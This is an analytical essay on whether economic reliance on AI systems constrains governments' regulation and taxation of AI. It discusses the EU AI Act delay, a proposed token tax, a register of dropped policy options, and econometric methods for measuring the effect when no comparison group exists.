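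The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. As National Law Review reports, the duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Those for AI built into products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The formal proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), had no impact assessment. It described the changes as technical and stated that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared", although people had been arguing about several options for months.

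| Option | Who raised or supported it | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original dates | The Commission in public until September 2025; consumer groups | Rejected it as possibly unworkable or extremely costly |
| Stop the clock for two years, including on rules for general-purpose models | Chief executives | Did not propose it |
| Simply set later dates | Discussed with national governments in December 2025 | Preferred a flexible start |
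| Start the duties once standards or guidance are ready, with fixed end dates | The Commission | Proposed it |

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, compares the delay with only one alternative, no postponement. Staff could also have assessed delaying the fines but not the duties, or a shorter delay supported by temporary guidance.

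The Commission gave three main reasons for the delay. Technical standards explaining how to comply were late, many countries had not yet set up the authorities and testing bodies the Act requires, and both problems would raise firms' costs. It estimated that waiting for standards would save firms €68 million to €204 million a year, assuming that missing standards would raise yearly compliance and verification costs of €200 million to €600 million by 34%.

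The 34% came from a survey with 44 responses from companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. On this question, 20% expected costs to rise by over 80%, about 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and about 27% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Counting the top group as 80%, the next two at their midpoints and those who gave no figure as zero produces an average of exactly 34%. Leaving out those who gave no figure would raise it to about 57%. With either average, the savings are tiny compared with the EU economy.

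### Why the Commission changed course

Late standards explain the delay fairly well. MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's analysis, reports that the committee writing the standards had indicated the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after the first duties were due. The proposal gave firms six or twelve more months to adapt, depending on the type of system, which leads to June or December 2027. The final dates are six to eight months later than that, which seems a reasonable margin given that the standards had already been delayed.

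The EU's data protection authorities, which do not have to attract investment, accepted that changing the timetable might be justified. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, they also warned against making the core duties depend too heavily on standards. The European Commission itself told national governments in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that firms can comply without standards.

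In the same presentation, the Commission conceded that the original timetable "did not match the time required for the implementation processes". The explanation is therefore partly that legislators made a simple mistake in the first law, setting dates that the people writing the standards could not meet.

Lobbying could also explain the delay, since the chief executives asked for a pause in July 2025 and the Commission proposed one in November. But the executives had also wanted relief from the rules for general-purpose models, and those rules started on time. The Commission had published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies follow them. It delayed the duties that lacked compliance tools and kept the ones that had a tool, although companies had lobbied against both. This favours missing standards over lobbying as the explanation for the delay.

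But late standards can't explain everything in the proposal. The Commission also wanted to end companies' duty to ensure that staff understood AI, and to stop requiring registration of some systems that the Act exempts from the high-risk rules. Neither change depended on a missing standard, and both fit a wider campaign to cut the cost of regulation. Parliament and national governments kept a softer version of the training duty, so here the Commission proposed a weaker rule than legislators were willing to pass.

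Fear of losing investment is plausible but hard to find in the record. After refusing to pause the Act at the July briefing (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025), Regnier said that Europe should become an "AI continent" and mentioned 76 applications to build very large AI computing centres. Officials hoping for that investment had a reason to avoid seeming hostile to AI companies. But the estimate of savings counts compliance costs, not investment that might go elsewhere, and it doesn't show how worried anyone was.

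The official reasons do not include pressure from foreign governments. This is weak evidence that there was none, because officials would be unlikely to admit to such pressure in a legislative proposal.

Nothing in these documents shows that reliance on AI-run production caused the delay. Commission staff cited figures that 13.5% of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI, as did 41% of large ones. Those numbers have presumably risen, but a company that uses a chatbot may be able to carry on without it. The officials were concerned with the cost of complying and with bringing new systems to market, and did not argue that existing production would stop.

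The same amendment also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The EU was evidently still willing to prohibit some uses of AI, although it's hard to think of an essential industry that depends on the banned ones.

### A tax that exists mostly on paper

Kulveit and colleagues list progressive taxes on AI revenue among their possible remedies. They warn that the more value is lost to such measures, the more reason companies have to get around them, and that countries that forgo AI's economic benefits may fall behind. The remedy therefore depends on whether governments are still willing to use it.

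*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes research on one kind of AI tax, the *token tax*. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies already charge for them. Under a 10% tax, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would pay $0.10 in tax. The country where the customer is billed would collect it, so a provider couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centre.

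Taxes on work are governments' largest source of revenue, and automation could shrink them. Irwin and colleagues cite a model by the economists Korinek and Lockwood in which the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP, is:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40% to 80%, maximum revenue falls from about 46% of GDP to 18%. A tax on AI use could replace some of the lost revenue.

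Irwin and colleagues name no government that has considered a token tax, but a finance ministry may have examined one and dropped it without publishing anything. The closest precedent they discuss is the digital services tax, which several European countries imposed on large internet companies, many of them American. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to withdraw it. A government that drops a token tax may therefore be more worried about US retaliation than about losing any AI service. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one acting alone.

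Officials could also reject the tax because they doubt it would work. Providers can misreport how many tokens they use, and companies that run their own models would have no provider to bill them. Irwin and colleagues describe three ways to check the count, but acknowledge that only the most intrusive, in which auditors see how the provider's model generates its output, would currently be reliable. The idea is also new, so we can infer almost nothing about constraint from the absence of a bill.

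The tax would be a fairly weak test of whether governments are willing to tax AI-run production, because it would apply only to final consumption. A factory run by AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used to make its products. A levy on business use would be a more direct test, though it would probably do more economic damage.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to legislate before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But they also suggest collecting the tax only once AI profits or economic growth reach transformative levels, when reliance could be much greater. Parliament could do both by passing the tax now and setting a threshold at which it starts automatically. A later government that feared the reaction would then have to repeal or postpone the tax in public, as the EU had to do with its high-risk duties, whereas without the law it could just never propose the tax.

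### A register of dropped options

Public statements are a poor record of what officials are considering. At the July 2025 briefing where Regnier ruled out a pause, a journalist mentioned an interview that week with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. According to the journalist, she had said the Commission would decide the following month whether to stop the clock.

A dated register could record such options while officials are still considering them. Whenever officials drafted or costed a rule or tax on AI, they would record the date, the policy instrument, its rate or scope, and the sectors it would affect. If they dropped or weakened it, they would add the stage at which this happened, the reason, and any contact with companies or foreign governments. An independent body, such as the national audit office, would hold the register and time-stamp each entry so that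 nobody could change it unnoticed.

The register should also list a standard set of policies from other countries and from research, including the token tax. Each year officials would record whether anyone had discussed each one.

To measure the proposal gap, the audit office would also need to know what officials wanted. Before lawyers and economists reviewed a policy's feasibility, each official working on it would privately answer two questions and seal the answers:

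- Which version would you choose now?
- Which would you choose if you were certain that AI providers and the businesses using their systems would carry on as before, and that no foreign government would retaliate?

The second answer comes close to a sincere preference, although it leaves out fear of voters and courts. The difference between the two answers shows how much officials were already holding back before the review. The proposal gap is the difference between the second answer and the eventual proposal. Some of it may arise because the review uncovers a genuine flaw, so officials should answer the second question again afterwards. If an official with no reaction to fear would have wanted a 10% levy before the review and 6% after it, but proposed 2%, then learning explains 4 points of the gap and fear could explain the other 4.

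Officials should also state how likely they think a bad reaction is. An event study of AI policy announcements would partly test their fears. It should include the shares of companies that use AI heavily as well as those that sell it, since the users' shares would be more likely to fall if investors expected production to stop. The register would help with timing by showing when an option first existed and whether officials had softened it before investors heard about it.

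### The pattern that would point to reliance

If reliance on AI-run production constrains policy, the proposal gap should be larger in sectors that rely on it more, even if companies lobby equally hard across sectors. The gap should be smaller where there is a fallback, such as trained staff or a second AI supplier that could take over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that people may keep control after delegating a great deal to AI if they can still replace the systems.

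Suppose officials would like a 10% levy on business use of AI in four sectors, and lobbying is the same in each. Reliance is the share of a sector's output that comes from AI-run production. Fallback is the share of *that* output which the sector could restore within a month if its AI systems stopped. The gap in percentage points is:

1 + 10 × reliance × (1 − fallback)

| Sector | Reliance | Fallback | Sealed choice | Proposal | Gap |
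|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | 20% | 0% | 10% | 7% | 3 points |
| Payments | 80% | 0% | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Legal services | 20% | 75% | 10% | 8.5% | 1.5 points |
| Freight | 80% | 75% | 10% | 7% | 3 points |

The gap is 6 points larger in the high-reliance sector than in the low-reliance sector when there is no fallback, but only 1.5 points larger when there is one. If lobbying alone explained the gap, it would be the same in all four sectors. If officials simply thought the levy was a bad idea, their sealed choices would be low and there would be little gap anywhere.

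If governments instead feared losing AI companies' own jobs and investment, the gap would depend on where those companies had their offices and data centres. A country that hosts no AI companies but uses their systems in its banks and ports would show a small gap if this fear were the cause, and a large gap if reliance on the systems were the cause.

Real data would be much noisier. Suppose the gap typically varies by 4 points among sectors of the same kind, and researchers have ten sectors in each of the four groups. The standard error for the 6-point difference would be about 1.8, so they would probably detect it. But the effect of the fallback is the difference between two differences, 6 minus 1.5, or 4.5 points. Its standard error would be about 2.5, so the estimate would be suggestive at best. Doubling the number of sectors to 80 would reduce the standard error to about 1.8, but most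 governments don't write separate AI policies for 80 sectors, so researchers would have to combine several countries or years.

Holding lobbying constant could also hide part of the effect, because an AI provider's warning about interrupted payments works only if the country relies on the provider. Researchers should therefore report results with and without this control. They should also expect some of the most important companies to lobby very little, as U.S. Steel apparently did in Gary.

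Sectors with a fallback may differ in other ways. A cautious ministry, for example, might both insist on backup staff and propose higher levies. Following the same sector as its fallback improves would help separate these explanations, and funding fallbacks in a random order would help more. If the gap shrank first in the sectors funded first, the evidence that reliance caused it would be much more convincing.

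A regulator could measure the fallback by having companies switch off an AI system for a day under controlled conditions and recording how much output they lose. Asking companies whether they have a fallback is not enough. The drills would need repeating because fallbacks can disappear. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms invest less in human skills once they expect AI to take over a task. A bank may therefore have enough trained staff this year and too few in five years, without anyone having decided to give up the fallback.

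The proposal gap can also shrink because officials stop wanting what they think they can't get. Suppose officials responsible for payments once wanted a 10% levy and proposed 1%, but ten years later want 4% and still propose 1%. The gap has fallen from 9 points to 3 even though policy hasn't changed. Researchers should track the sealed choices as well as the gap, and check whether the choices fall fastest in sectors with high reliance. Comparing newcomers with long-serving colleagues would give some indication of whether officials had adapted or had sincerely decided that AI is better left untaxed.

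### How officials could game the register

The simplest way to evade a register is to write nothing down. Officials could discuss a sensitive option by telephone, or ask for an informal legal opinion before the register opens and draft only the options that pass. A ministry could also describe its final choice as technical and say there were no options to compare, as the Commission did in November 2025. An empty entry should therefore prompt questions, and the audit office could interview a random sample of staff about the policies on its standard list.

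Officials may also exaggerate. A minister who expects historians to open the sealed statements could write down a bold tax that he never wanted, which would make the gap look larger. A ministry could fill the register with absurd proposals to look open-minded. Asking several officials separately would make it harder for one person to distort the record. Counting only options that somebody had costed would exclude decoys that took little effort to invent, but it would also exclude ideas that officials abandoned before anyone costed them, so researchers should count those separately.

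The stated reasons are the easiest evidence to manipulate. A ministry that dropped a token tax because it feared the provider could say the tax was difficult to enforce, and this could well be true. Outside specialists could assess the same drafts without knowing what happened to them. If they repeatedly judged designs enforceable that ministries had rejected as unenforceable, the official reasons would deserve less trust.

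If the register opens after a year, officials will write their statements with newspapers in mind, and companies will learn which threats worked. Officials may be more candid if it stays closed for thirty years, but the country will learn too late that its choices were narrowing. The audit office could publish yearly totals by sector and keep individual statements sealed for perhaps ten years. In small ministries even the totals might identify people, so the office would have to combine several years or departments. It should also start the register while some sectors still rely little on AI, because otherwise there will be nothing to compare the others with.

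### When reliance pays for more policy

Reliance on AI-run production could also widen the policy space. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states run largely by AI might have higher tax revenues and more efficient public services. Suppose AI-run production adds 200 units to an economy of 1,000 and the government collects 20% of the addition. If its other revenue doesn't fall, the government has 40 more units to spend on pensions, health care or payments to people who lose their jobs. It might then revive policies it had dropped as unaffordable.

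Norway has relied on oil revenue for decades and still taxes oil companies' profits at a marginal rate of 78%. Companies can't move the oil fields. Data centres are also hard to move once built, and a tax collected where customers are would apply wherever the computers are. A government may therefore be able to tax AI-run production heavily while depending on it.

Norway's governments have still kept licensing new exploration. A state may be free to take a large share of an industry's income and still be reluctant to stop or slow it. An interruption costs the state more as that revenue grows. If AI-run production supplies 5% of a government's yearly revenue, a month without it costs about 0.4% of the year's total. If it supplies 30%, the same month costs 2.5%.

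The register should therefore record spending, taxes and interruptions separately. If reliance widens the whole policy space, officials can be expected to draft and adopt more policies of all three kinds as AI revenue grows. If it widens only what governments can afford, new spending programmes should appear while proposals to suspend an unsafe system, require human decisions or limit AI in essential services become milder or disappear. If a government uses some of the money to maintain fallbacks, the gap for those proposals should shrink even as reliance grows.

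## When every country relies on the same AI systems: measuring without a comparison group

A complete register of dropped options could show that governments were proposing less than they used to, but not why. The usual way to find out would be to compare governments that rely on AI-run production with governments that don't, much as Crenson compared Gary with East Chicago. If every country comes to rely on the same systems, that comparison will no longer be possible.

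### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The standard method is *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Suppose governments in countries that came to rely on AI used to make 10 proposals per term to tax or restrict large technology companies and now make 6, while governments elsewhere went from 10 to 9.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
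| Reliant countries | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Other countries | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Difference | | | −3 |

The other countries lost 1 proposal for reasons unrelated to reliance, perhaps because voters lost interest. If the reliant countries would have lost 1 for the same reasons, reliance accounts for 3 of the 4 they lost. This estimate requires that both groups would have changed by the same amount without reliance, an assumption known as *parallel trends*. They can start at different levels.

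When every country is reliant, researchers see only the fall from 10 proposals to 6 and can't remove the common trend. Reliance had no effect if governments would have cut their proposals to 6 anyway, but it prevented 6 if they would have raised them to 12. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist replacing people with AI will eventually lose out to those who don't, which is a reason to expect the comparison group to shrink.

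Comparing countries that rely on AI with countries that don't can fail well before every country relies on it, because those that don't may change their policies in response to those that do. Economists call this *spillover*. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) illustrates it with police protection in Buenos Aires after the 1994 attack on a Jewish centre. If guards drive car thieves into nearby streets, thefts on those streets no longer indicate what would have happened without the guards.

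In the example above, suppose the other governments see reliant countries dropping AI levies and drop 2 extra proposals of their own, so they end at 7 instead of 9. The comparison then attributes only 1 lost proposal to reliance (4 minus 3), although the true figure is 3. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) explains that the method subtracts the spillover from the effect it is meant to estimate. The error can also go the other way. If the other governments made 2 extra proposals, hoping to set a standard that reliant countries had given up on, they would end at 11 and the estimate would be 5.

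Researchers can leave out the countries most likely to have copied the policy, if they can identify them. Celli and colleagues point out that leaving out too many discards good comparisons, while leaving out too few keeps contaminated ones. Although distance is a reasonable guide to where car thieves go, New Zealand's wait for rulings on Australia's tobacco law suggests that it is a poor guide to where policies spread.

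### How concentrated reliance is now

The world is a long way from complete reliance on the same AI systems. Even in the United States, many businesses don't pay for AI. Ramp, which manages business expenses, can see which AI companies its customers pay. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 56.8% of those customers paid for some AI in October 2026. The median firm spent about $16 per employee a month, probably on only a few chatbot subscriptions, while the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200.

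FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that these figures miss free tools and AI built into other software. It also reports large differences between industries, with AI use highest in software, publishing and finance and lowest in construction, hotels and restaurants.

The supply of AI is much more concentrated than its use. In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2026) estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 88% of companies' spending on calling models from their own software in 2025, and 95% in 2026. But the ranking of the three depends heavily on the measure.

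| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on calling models, 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Share of spending on calling models, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of Ramp's businesses paying the company, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |
| Share of firms naming it as their main platform for AI agents, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% |

The last row comes from Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026), which covers 162 firms. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an earlier survey of 100 large companies, put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56%. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI. Each investor found the company it backs in the lead, but both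 findings may be right because the surveys differ in date and method.

The shares also move quickly. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI among Ramp's businesses for the first time in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%. This suggests that few customers are tied to a single supplier, though it doesn't show how many switched, because a business can pay both companies.

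Comparable figures for governments are hard to find. Kelley's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that US agencies could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models from August 2026. A month later, the Pentagon still labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although the commerce secretary had indicated that the company and the president were "in tune" (FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026)). So even a single government doesn't rely on one supplier throughout.

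Countries can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Menlo Ventures estimates that open-source models account for 19% of use, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. China has suppliers of its own, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and France has Mistral. Governments can block some of these alternatives. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies complained that a planned clause in US government contracts might exclude open-source AI.

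Variety among suppliers helps with measurement. A country that runs an open-weight model may rely on AI as much as its neighbours do, but no foreign company can cut it off. If its government makes bolder proposals than governments that rent their models, fear of the supplier is a likely reason for the other governments' caution. If it is just as cautious, its officials may be afraid of interrupting production, whoever supplies the model.

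### When ministries draft with the same models

Policy options could also converge without anyone fearing a reaction. Suppose ministries in thirty countries ask the same model how to pay for pensions, and it gives each of them the same five ideas. Other ideas would disappear from all thirty countries at once. A researcher who counted the options might attribute the missing ideas to fear of AI companies, even though officials had never seen them.

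Countries that use different companies' models might still not provide much of a comparison group. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of pairs of answers from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek's model and one of OpenAI's, so a country that uses a domestic supplier may still get ideas similar to those from a foreign one.

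These scores are hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues had no suitable comparison group either. Two answers to the same question will be fairly similar even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used for convergence. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same questions would be.

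The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 models, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Many people would probably say the same, and answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics tested. The researchers also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so a ministry that wants unusual options may be able to get them by wording its request differently.

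The evidence is better on how models change what people write. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let a randomly chosen 55 use a language model. Essays by heavy users were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. But people chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have used it more.

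Their second experiment avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small changes in different directions, while all three companies' models made larger changes in the same direction. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked to correct only the grammar wrote that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". A similar edit to a ministry's memo would turn a doubt about a policy into a condition for going ahead with it.

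*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered experiment on writing metaphors, found that a group's ideas became less varied when AI supplied them. Diverse groups kept their advantage with AI assistance only when people still generated the ideas. Officials might therefore keep a wider range of options by listing their own before they consult a model.

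The evidence closest to legislation comes from public comments on draft US federal rules. At least seven agencies already use AI to help analyse these comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked five models to comment on proposals from 558 rulemakings and compared their comments with those people had sent. Only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched one that a person had made. The table compares one model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with the human commenters.

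| Share of points that | People | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend changing the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Oppose the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue about what is right or fair | 26.6% | 4.5% |

Telling the models to write as a union, a company or another interested party had little effect on which real arguments their responses included. An official who relied on such a model would get many ways to adjust a draft but few reasons to abandon it or add something new, so the options would cluster around what the ministry had already written.

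The comparison exaggerates this tendency somewhat. Spangher and colleagues in effect asked the models how a rule should change, which invites amendments, whereas people often write to an agency because they object. The models commented on drafts rather than writing them, and they are older than those agencies can now use. The study also compared models with people and didn't compare ministries with one another, so it doesn't show that two countries using the same model would get the same law.

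To separate the effect of shared AI drafting from fear of AI companies, researchers could also count the options ministries consider on subjects where those companies have nothing to lose, such as school meals. If ministries consider a third fewer distinct options for both school meals and AI levies, shared drafting is the more likely cause. If the options narrow only for AI levies, fear becomes more plausible. A model might also favour the company that made it, so researchers should put the same questions about AI taxes to several companies' models.

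Officials' sealed statements of what they want would not be enough to show whether AI systems had constrained policy. An official who learned about the options from a model may sincerely want one of the five it listed, much as Labour politicians came to believe in the caution they had adopted. The proposal gap would then be zero even if the model had limited the options the official considered.

### What could replace the comparison group

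A country's own past can replace other countries as the comparison. If its governments made 13, 12, 11 and then 10 proposals in the four terms before it relied on AI, continuing the trend gives a forecast of 9 for the next term. If the government makes 6, the shortfall is 3. Celli and colleagues show that such forecasts can recover the total effect even when spillover reaches every country, which comparisons between countries cannot do.

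Forecasts depend on three assumptions: that governments did not change their behaviour before the period of reliance began, that the old pattern would otherwise have continued, and that the past predicts the future fairly accurately. The first is awkward here because anticipation is the subject of study. A government that hopes to attract data centres may soften its rules years before its economy depends on them, and that caution would then be part of the forecast's baseline.

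AI will probably create new things to regulate, so forecasts based on past proposals are likely to become less accurate and are most useful for the first few years. Suppose the forecast is 9 proposals and the government makes 6, a shortfall of 3. If an unafraid government would have made 14, the true shortfall is 8. Researchers can test their forecasts on earlier terms whose outcomes they already know. If those forecasts were typically wrong by 2 proposals, a shortfall of 3 is only weak evidence of constraint.

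Even when every country relies on AI, some may rely on it more than others. Suppose AI-run production supplies 40% of output in some countries, whose proposals fall from 10 to 7.5, and 80% in others, whose proposals fall from 10 to 6. The extra 40 points of reliance are associated with 1.5 fewer proposals. If each point has the same effect, reliance accounts for 3 of the 4 proposals lost in the second group, and the common trend accounts for the other 1. But if governments become cautious once reliance reaches 30%, and no more so after that, proposals will fall by the same amount in both groups and the comparison will show no effect of reliance, even though there was one.

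Countries that become reliant at different times can be compared for a while. If one country becomes reliant in 2028, another in 2032 and a third in 2036, the second and third can serve as comparisons for the first until 2032, and the third alone can until 2036, after which no comparison country is left. These comparisons also require that the late adopters were on the same trend as the early ones and had not begun to adjust before becoming reliant.

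Researchers who start collecting data late have no data on early adopters from before they adopted. *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025) explains that this makes it impossible to identify the effect on a group exposed from the first period. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) drops such groups because, without further assumptions, they also can't serve as comparisons for other groups.

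Comparing sectors within a country removes national influences such as elections and recessions, but it works only if constraint in one sector doesn't spread to the other. *Three's a crowd* (2026) makes a similar assumption for comparisons of this kind, allowing effects to spread within a group but not between groups. The assumption is doubtful if one company supplies both banks and publishers, because ministers might weaken a rule on publishing for fear of upsetting the banks' supplier. Suppose proposals on payments fall by 4 and those on publishing by 2, and the national trend accounts for 1 in each. Fear then accounts for a fall of 3 in payments and 1 in publishing, but subtracting one sector's fall from the other's gives an effect on payments of only 2.

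An AI outage can show whether officials' fears were justified. Its timing is usually unrelated to policy, so researchers can compare the output a sector lost with the loss officials had expected. But a few hours without AI is too short for a ministry to draft anything, and officials may be more afraid afterwards.

Researchers can learn more about policy from a lasting change of supplier. If a government proposes stricter rules for an AI company soon after replacing it, the government had probably been holding back because it depended on that company. This inference holds only if the government changed suppliers for an unrelated reason, such as the end of a contract. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would be a poor test because the two sides had already fallen out. Replacing one AI company with another also doesn't show what a government would do if it didn't need AI.

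Governments could also create a comparison group on purpose. Suppose a country has 40 regional health authorities that set their own rules for AI in hospitals, and it draws lots to choose 10 that will keep enough trained staff and hold regular drills so that they can work without AI. If those 10 propose stricter rules than the other 30, their ability to cope with an interruption is the likely reason, because the draw made the two groups similar on average. The comparison would not measure the effect of fears that all 40 share, such as damage to the national economy.

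A drafting office that works without language models could receive the same brief as an ordinary ministry team and list its options before seeing the team's. The difference between the two lists would measure how far the models had narrowed the choice. It would not measure the effect of fear, because the office's staff would live in the same country that relies on AI as the ministry team.

### What has to start before reliance spreads

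Some of these substitutes are available only to countries that prepare for them.

| Substitute | What to set up | Latest useful start |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from past records | Register of dropped options | Several terms before heavy reliance |
| Differences in degree | Yearly measure of reliance, defined the same way everywhere | While countries still differ widely |
| Differences in timing | Dates of adoption and records of proposals | Before the first countries become reliant |
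| Sectors | Register entries by sector | While some sectors use little AI |
| Outages and supplier changes | Officials' written expectations of the damage | Before each event |
| Regions able to work without AI | Draw of lots, staff and regular practice | While trained staff are still available |
| Drafting office without models | Separate staff and briefs | While officials still draft unaided |

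The register is the most urgent, because nobody can reliably fill it in later. When Fairfield asked about older tax reforms, she found that people's memories had faded.

Shared drafting is easier to study after it has begun. Abdulhai and colleagues could compare models with people because someone had kept essays from 2021, before ChatGPT. Government archives hold option papers from the same period, when officials in different countries wrote them without a shared AI assistant. Researchers could measure how much those papers varied, then repeat the measurement every few years with new papers on the same subjects.
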